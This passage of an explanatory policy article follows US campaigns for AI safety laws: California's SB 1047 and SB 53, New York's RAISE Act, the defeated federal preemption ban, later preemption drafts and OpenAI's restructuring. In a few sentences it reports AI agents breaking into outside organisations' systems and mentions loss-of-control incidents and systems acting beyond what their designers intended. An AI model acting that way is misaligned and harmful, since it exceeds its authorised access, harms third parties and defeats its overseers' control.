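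The law may have only a modest effect on companies, since many already published safety plans voluntarily, as Revanur acknowledges. She thinks the bigger gain is that California is building the capacity to regulate AI, which it could use quickly if the federal government does not act. But she says the critical question is whether the offices enforcing the law will have enough experts and resources.

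Some of those involved think the veto did lasting damage. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local in 2026 that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, argued that it could have led to mandatory audits and measures to prevent that year's loss-of-control incidents. Calvin worked for one of the bill's co-sponsors, and nobody knows whether an auditor would have spotted the problems in time. Revanur suspects that SB 1047 may have asked for too much too soon, and Encode has since been more careful about the order of its demands.

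### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Wiener was still revising SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, and Encode supported it. New York's governor can negotiate changes with legislators before signing a bill, and the legislature passes these "chapter amendments" the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of December to decide whether to sign the act.

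In December, Hochul sent back a draft that replaced the whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She at first seemed to treat this as her final offer. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the legislators won back some of their bill before she signed it on 19 December.

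Companies must now report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, even if they only reasonably believe that one has happened. They must describe in detail how they will handle risks, whereas Hochul's draft required them to describe only how they would "approach" them. A new state office will oversee AI companies. But the sponsors lost their ban on releasing unsafe models. They also lost a test based on the cost of computing power, which would have covered start-ups with rich investors and little revenue, as well as some Chinese developers.

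Longterm Wiki's online reference page *S6953B / A6453B* gives the change in New York's fines. The table compares the two states' bills before and after the governors intervened.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE Act, as first passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for the strictest duties | Computing power and its cost | Computing power and revenue | Cost of computing power | Computing power and revenue |
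| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Campaigners disagree about whether a weak law makes stronger ones easier or harder to pass, and New York's experience offers evidence for both views. California's SB 53 gave Hochul a replacement for a stronger bill, but it also gave the sponsors a minimum to build on. Bores said they had shown that California's law was "not the ceiling". SB 53's overall effect on New York is unclear, because without it Hochul might have signed a stronger law or vetoed the bill. Revanur points to Illinois, whose legislature passed a bill in 2026 requiring outside audits. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois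 approach, which surprised Calvin, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

The case for campaigners' influence is weaker in New York than in California. City & State New York credits the late gains to the sponsors and legislative leaders. Groups such as Encode supported the bill and may have made legislators more determined, but no change in the text is clearly the result of their work. Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

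### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

The ten-year ban was part of the budget bill that the US House of Representatives narrowly passed in May 2025. It would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act before either governor could sign them. The ban was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and White House technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

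Campaigners asked people to phone their senators and sign a petition. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) announced the petition, which the group had organised with Consumer Reports, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Public Citizen and others. The Center for Humane Technology and Encode supported it. The signatures averaged about 1,200 per state, enough to show senators that some voters had noticed an obscure clause but too few to threaten anyone's seat.

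Other opponents were far more powerful. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Donald Trump's press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in writing to Congress against the ban. Forty state attorneys general also opposed it, as did groups including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. State officials had an interest in defending their own powers, whatever they thought about AI.

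Senate rules required the ban to be connected to the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort to pass it, tied it to federal grants for AI and broadband. According to Axios (2025), this backfired when campaigners warned that states which regulated AI could lose their share of the full $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the $500 million in new money. The warning gave senators with no opinion about AI a reason to worry about rural internet connections.

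Cruz nearly saved the ban through a deal with Marsha Blackburn, its loudest Republican opponent. The deal would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws. Groups then argued that Tennessee, Blackburn's state, could still lose its protections for children and artists through a loophole. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and helped propose removing the ban entirely. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep the ban.

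Fewer senators opposed the ban than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove it once he knew he had lost, and other supporters presumably did the same. A day earlier, enough Republicans might have backed the five-year version to pass it, so Blackburn's change of mind was decisive.

Cruz blamed "outside interests" for turning Blackburn against the deal, according to PBS. The culprits he listed included China, Newsom and a teachers' union leader. An opponent's complaint is usually better evidence of a campaign's influence than the campaign's own announcement, but Cruz had a reason to blame outsiders, since it let him avoid mentioning the Republican governors.

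Blackburn also had reasons that had little to do with AI safety groups, and musicians might have persuaded her without those groups' help. Her state is home to Nashville's music industry, and she had worried that the ban would block Tennessee's Elvis Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strikes AI provision from tax bill*.

The coalition as a whole almost certainly affected the result, because the objections it spread about broadband and Tennessee were the ones that caused Cruz trouble. It is much less certain how much the AI-risk and humane-technology groups within it contributed. If any one of them had stayed out, the result would probably have been the same.

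### Later attempts at preemption

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, when Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill but left it out. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to find ways of withholding some broadband money from states with laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

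In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft House bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A leading House Democrat then undermined the draft. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes Democrats as split between those who wanted a compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation.

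By September, senators were negotiating a draft that offered more in exchange for overriding state laws. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). These powers are stronger than those California or New York has. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

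Supporters of preemption have clearly had to offer more in return for it. The 2025 ban offered states no federal rules, the June draft offered disclosure, and the September draft offered a power to stop a release. Revanur argues that the state laws gave campaigners the leverage to win these concessions, because opponents of preemption will not accept a federal law weaker than the laws they already have. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation have helped keep the opposition united, partly through monthly calls with hundreds of allies.

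Campaigners may have delayed preemption long enough for outside events to change the terms. Between June and September, AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, which gave senators their own reasons to want a power to block models. The delay is probably the campaigns' most important effect on Congress, but it is difficult to measure.

The bargain could still divide the coalition. A group that cares mainly about extinction might accept preemption of state laws in return for a strong federal power to block models, but a children's charity might then lose the state chatbot laws it had worked for. Revanur says trust between the groups makes such disagreements easier to settle, but no federal bill has yet been attractive enough to some of them to test this.

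### OpenAI's restructuring

Campaigners have also tried to influence OpenAI through the officials who supervise charities. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a company under the non-profit's control. In 2024 it planned to free the company from that control, which would have made it easier to raise money. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is registered, had the power to object because a charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose.

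Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was already suing to stop the company's restructuring. Encode filed a brief in support of blocking it during the case, arguing that the plan conflicted with OpenAI's founding purpose. The judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued.

In April 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter, "Not For Private Gain". They asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan and keep the non-profit in charge. About two weeks later OpenAI announced that the non-profit would retain control, and said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. The letter's organisers replied that the new plan could still leave the non-profit with much weaker powers than before.

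The attorneys general negotiated until October, then agreed not to oppose a revised restructuring. Their conditions address some of the letter's concerns:

- The non-profit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the non-profit can require changes to a model or stop its release.

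The non-profit also received about a quarter of the company's shares. These conditions are stricter than anything in SB 53, because the committee can prevent a release. But they depend on people willing to enforce them. When the deal was made, almost all of the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board, so in most disputes between the two they would have been supervising themselves.

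The timing makes it plausible that the letter helped. It gave the attorneys general a detailed legal argument and showed that well-known people would criticise them for approving the original plan. But both offices had good lawyers of their own and had begun examining the restructuring before the letter appeared, and Musk's lawsuit would have worried OpenAI even without the letter. Only the attorneys general know how much the campaigners' arguments affected the conditions they set.

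In 2025, while legislators were negotiating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy arrived at Calvin's home during dinner with a subpoena from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), Calvin accused the company of using its dispute with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics, and said it had implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode, which then had three full-time employees. OpenAI called the subpoena routine.

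Revanur found the episode stressful but also took it as a sign that powerful people had noticed Encode's work. Her inference is fair, but it does not show that Encode changed the restructuring. The episode may have hurt OpenAI more, because some of its employees publicly sided with Encode. Revanur thinks staff pressure is one reason OpenAI later supported audits in Illinois, but she is careful not to credit Encode with the change.

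### Who deserves the credit?

Several groups usually claim the same victory. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) credits a campaign led by Wiener and the three co-sponsors. A coalition of more than 20 organisations had also written to Newsom in support. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell's account of the moratorium's defeat, mostly lists her own actions and does not mention the petition.

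These claims can all be partly true. A bill may need a determined sponsor, a union that endorses it and a governor who wants to look responsible, so each can truthfully say that the law would not have passed without them. A donor who added up those claims would count the same law several times.

Campaigns' defeats also get less attention than their victories. SB 1047 is an exception because it came close to becoming law and had a successor. Most bills fail in committee with little notice, and the groups that supported them rarely publish an explanation. Revanur says Encode has had plenty of failures, but interviewers mostly ask about SB 53. Anyone who judges advocacy by its best-known cases will therefore overestimate how often it works.

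It is also easier to stop a bill than to pass one. AI-risk groups, conservatives worried about families and musicians worried about their voices could all oppose the moratorium without agreeing on what should replace it. To pass SB 53, its supporters had to agree on a text, win majorities in both houses and satisfy the governor, making concessions along the way. But a law stays in force until somebody repeals it, whereas opponents of preemption have had to block it repeatedly.

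### What the new Congress may do

Campaigners will have a better chance of passing federal laws when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes plans for bills on independent testing of advanced AI, companies' liability for harm, and electricity costs caused by data centres. Trahan intends to pursue both testing and liability. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies.

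The Center for Humane Technology and several AI-risk groups have long demanded testing and liability. But they may not have put these measures on the agenda, since constituents' electricity bills and the summer's break-ins also made AI more urgent. The plans that Reuters attributes to the party's leaders do not include a ban on superintelligence, although Representative Greg Casar proposed one in September. Casar also wants AI executives to testify under oath.

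President Trump can veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. Democrats could also add AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, much as Republicans tried to put the moratorium into the budget. Trump would then have to accept the rules or reject the whole bill.

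Committee chairs can hold hearings without the president's signature. In October Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to lead the House Science Committee, and other senior Democrats asked five AI companies to describe their security and report cases in which their systems had acted in ways their designers did not intend. From January, Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas if the companies do not answer. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that a law is more likely than most people expect.
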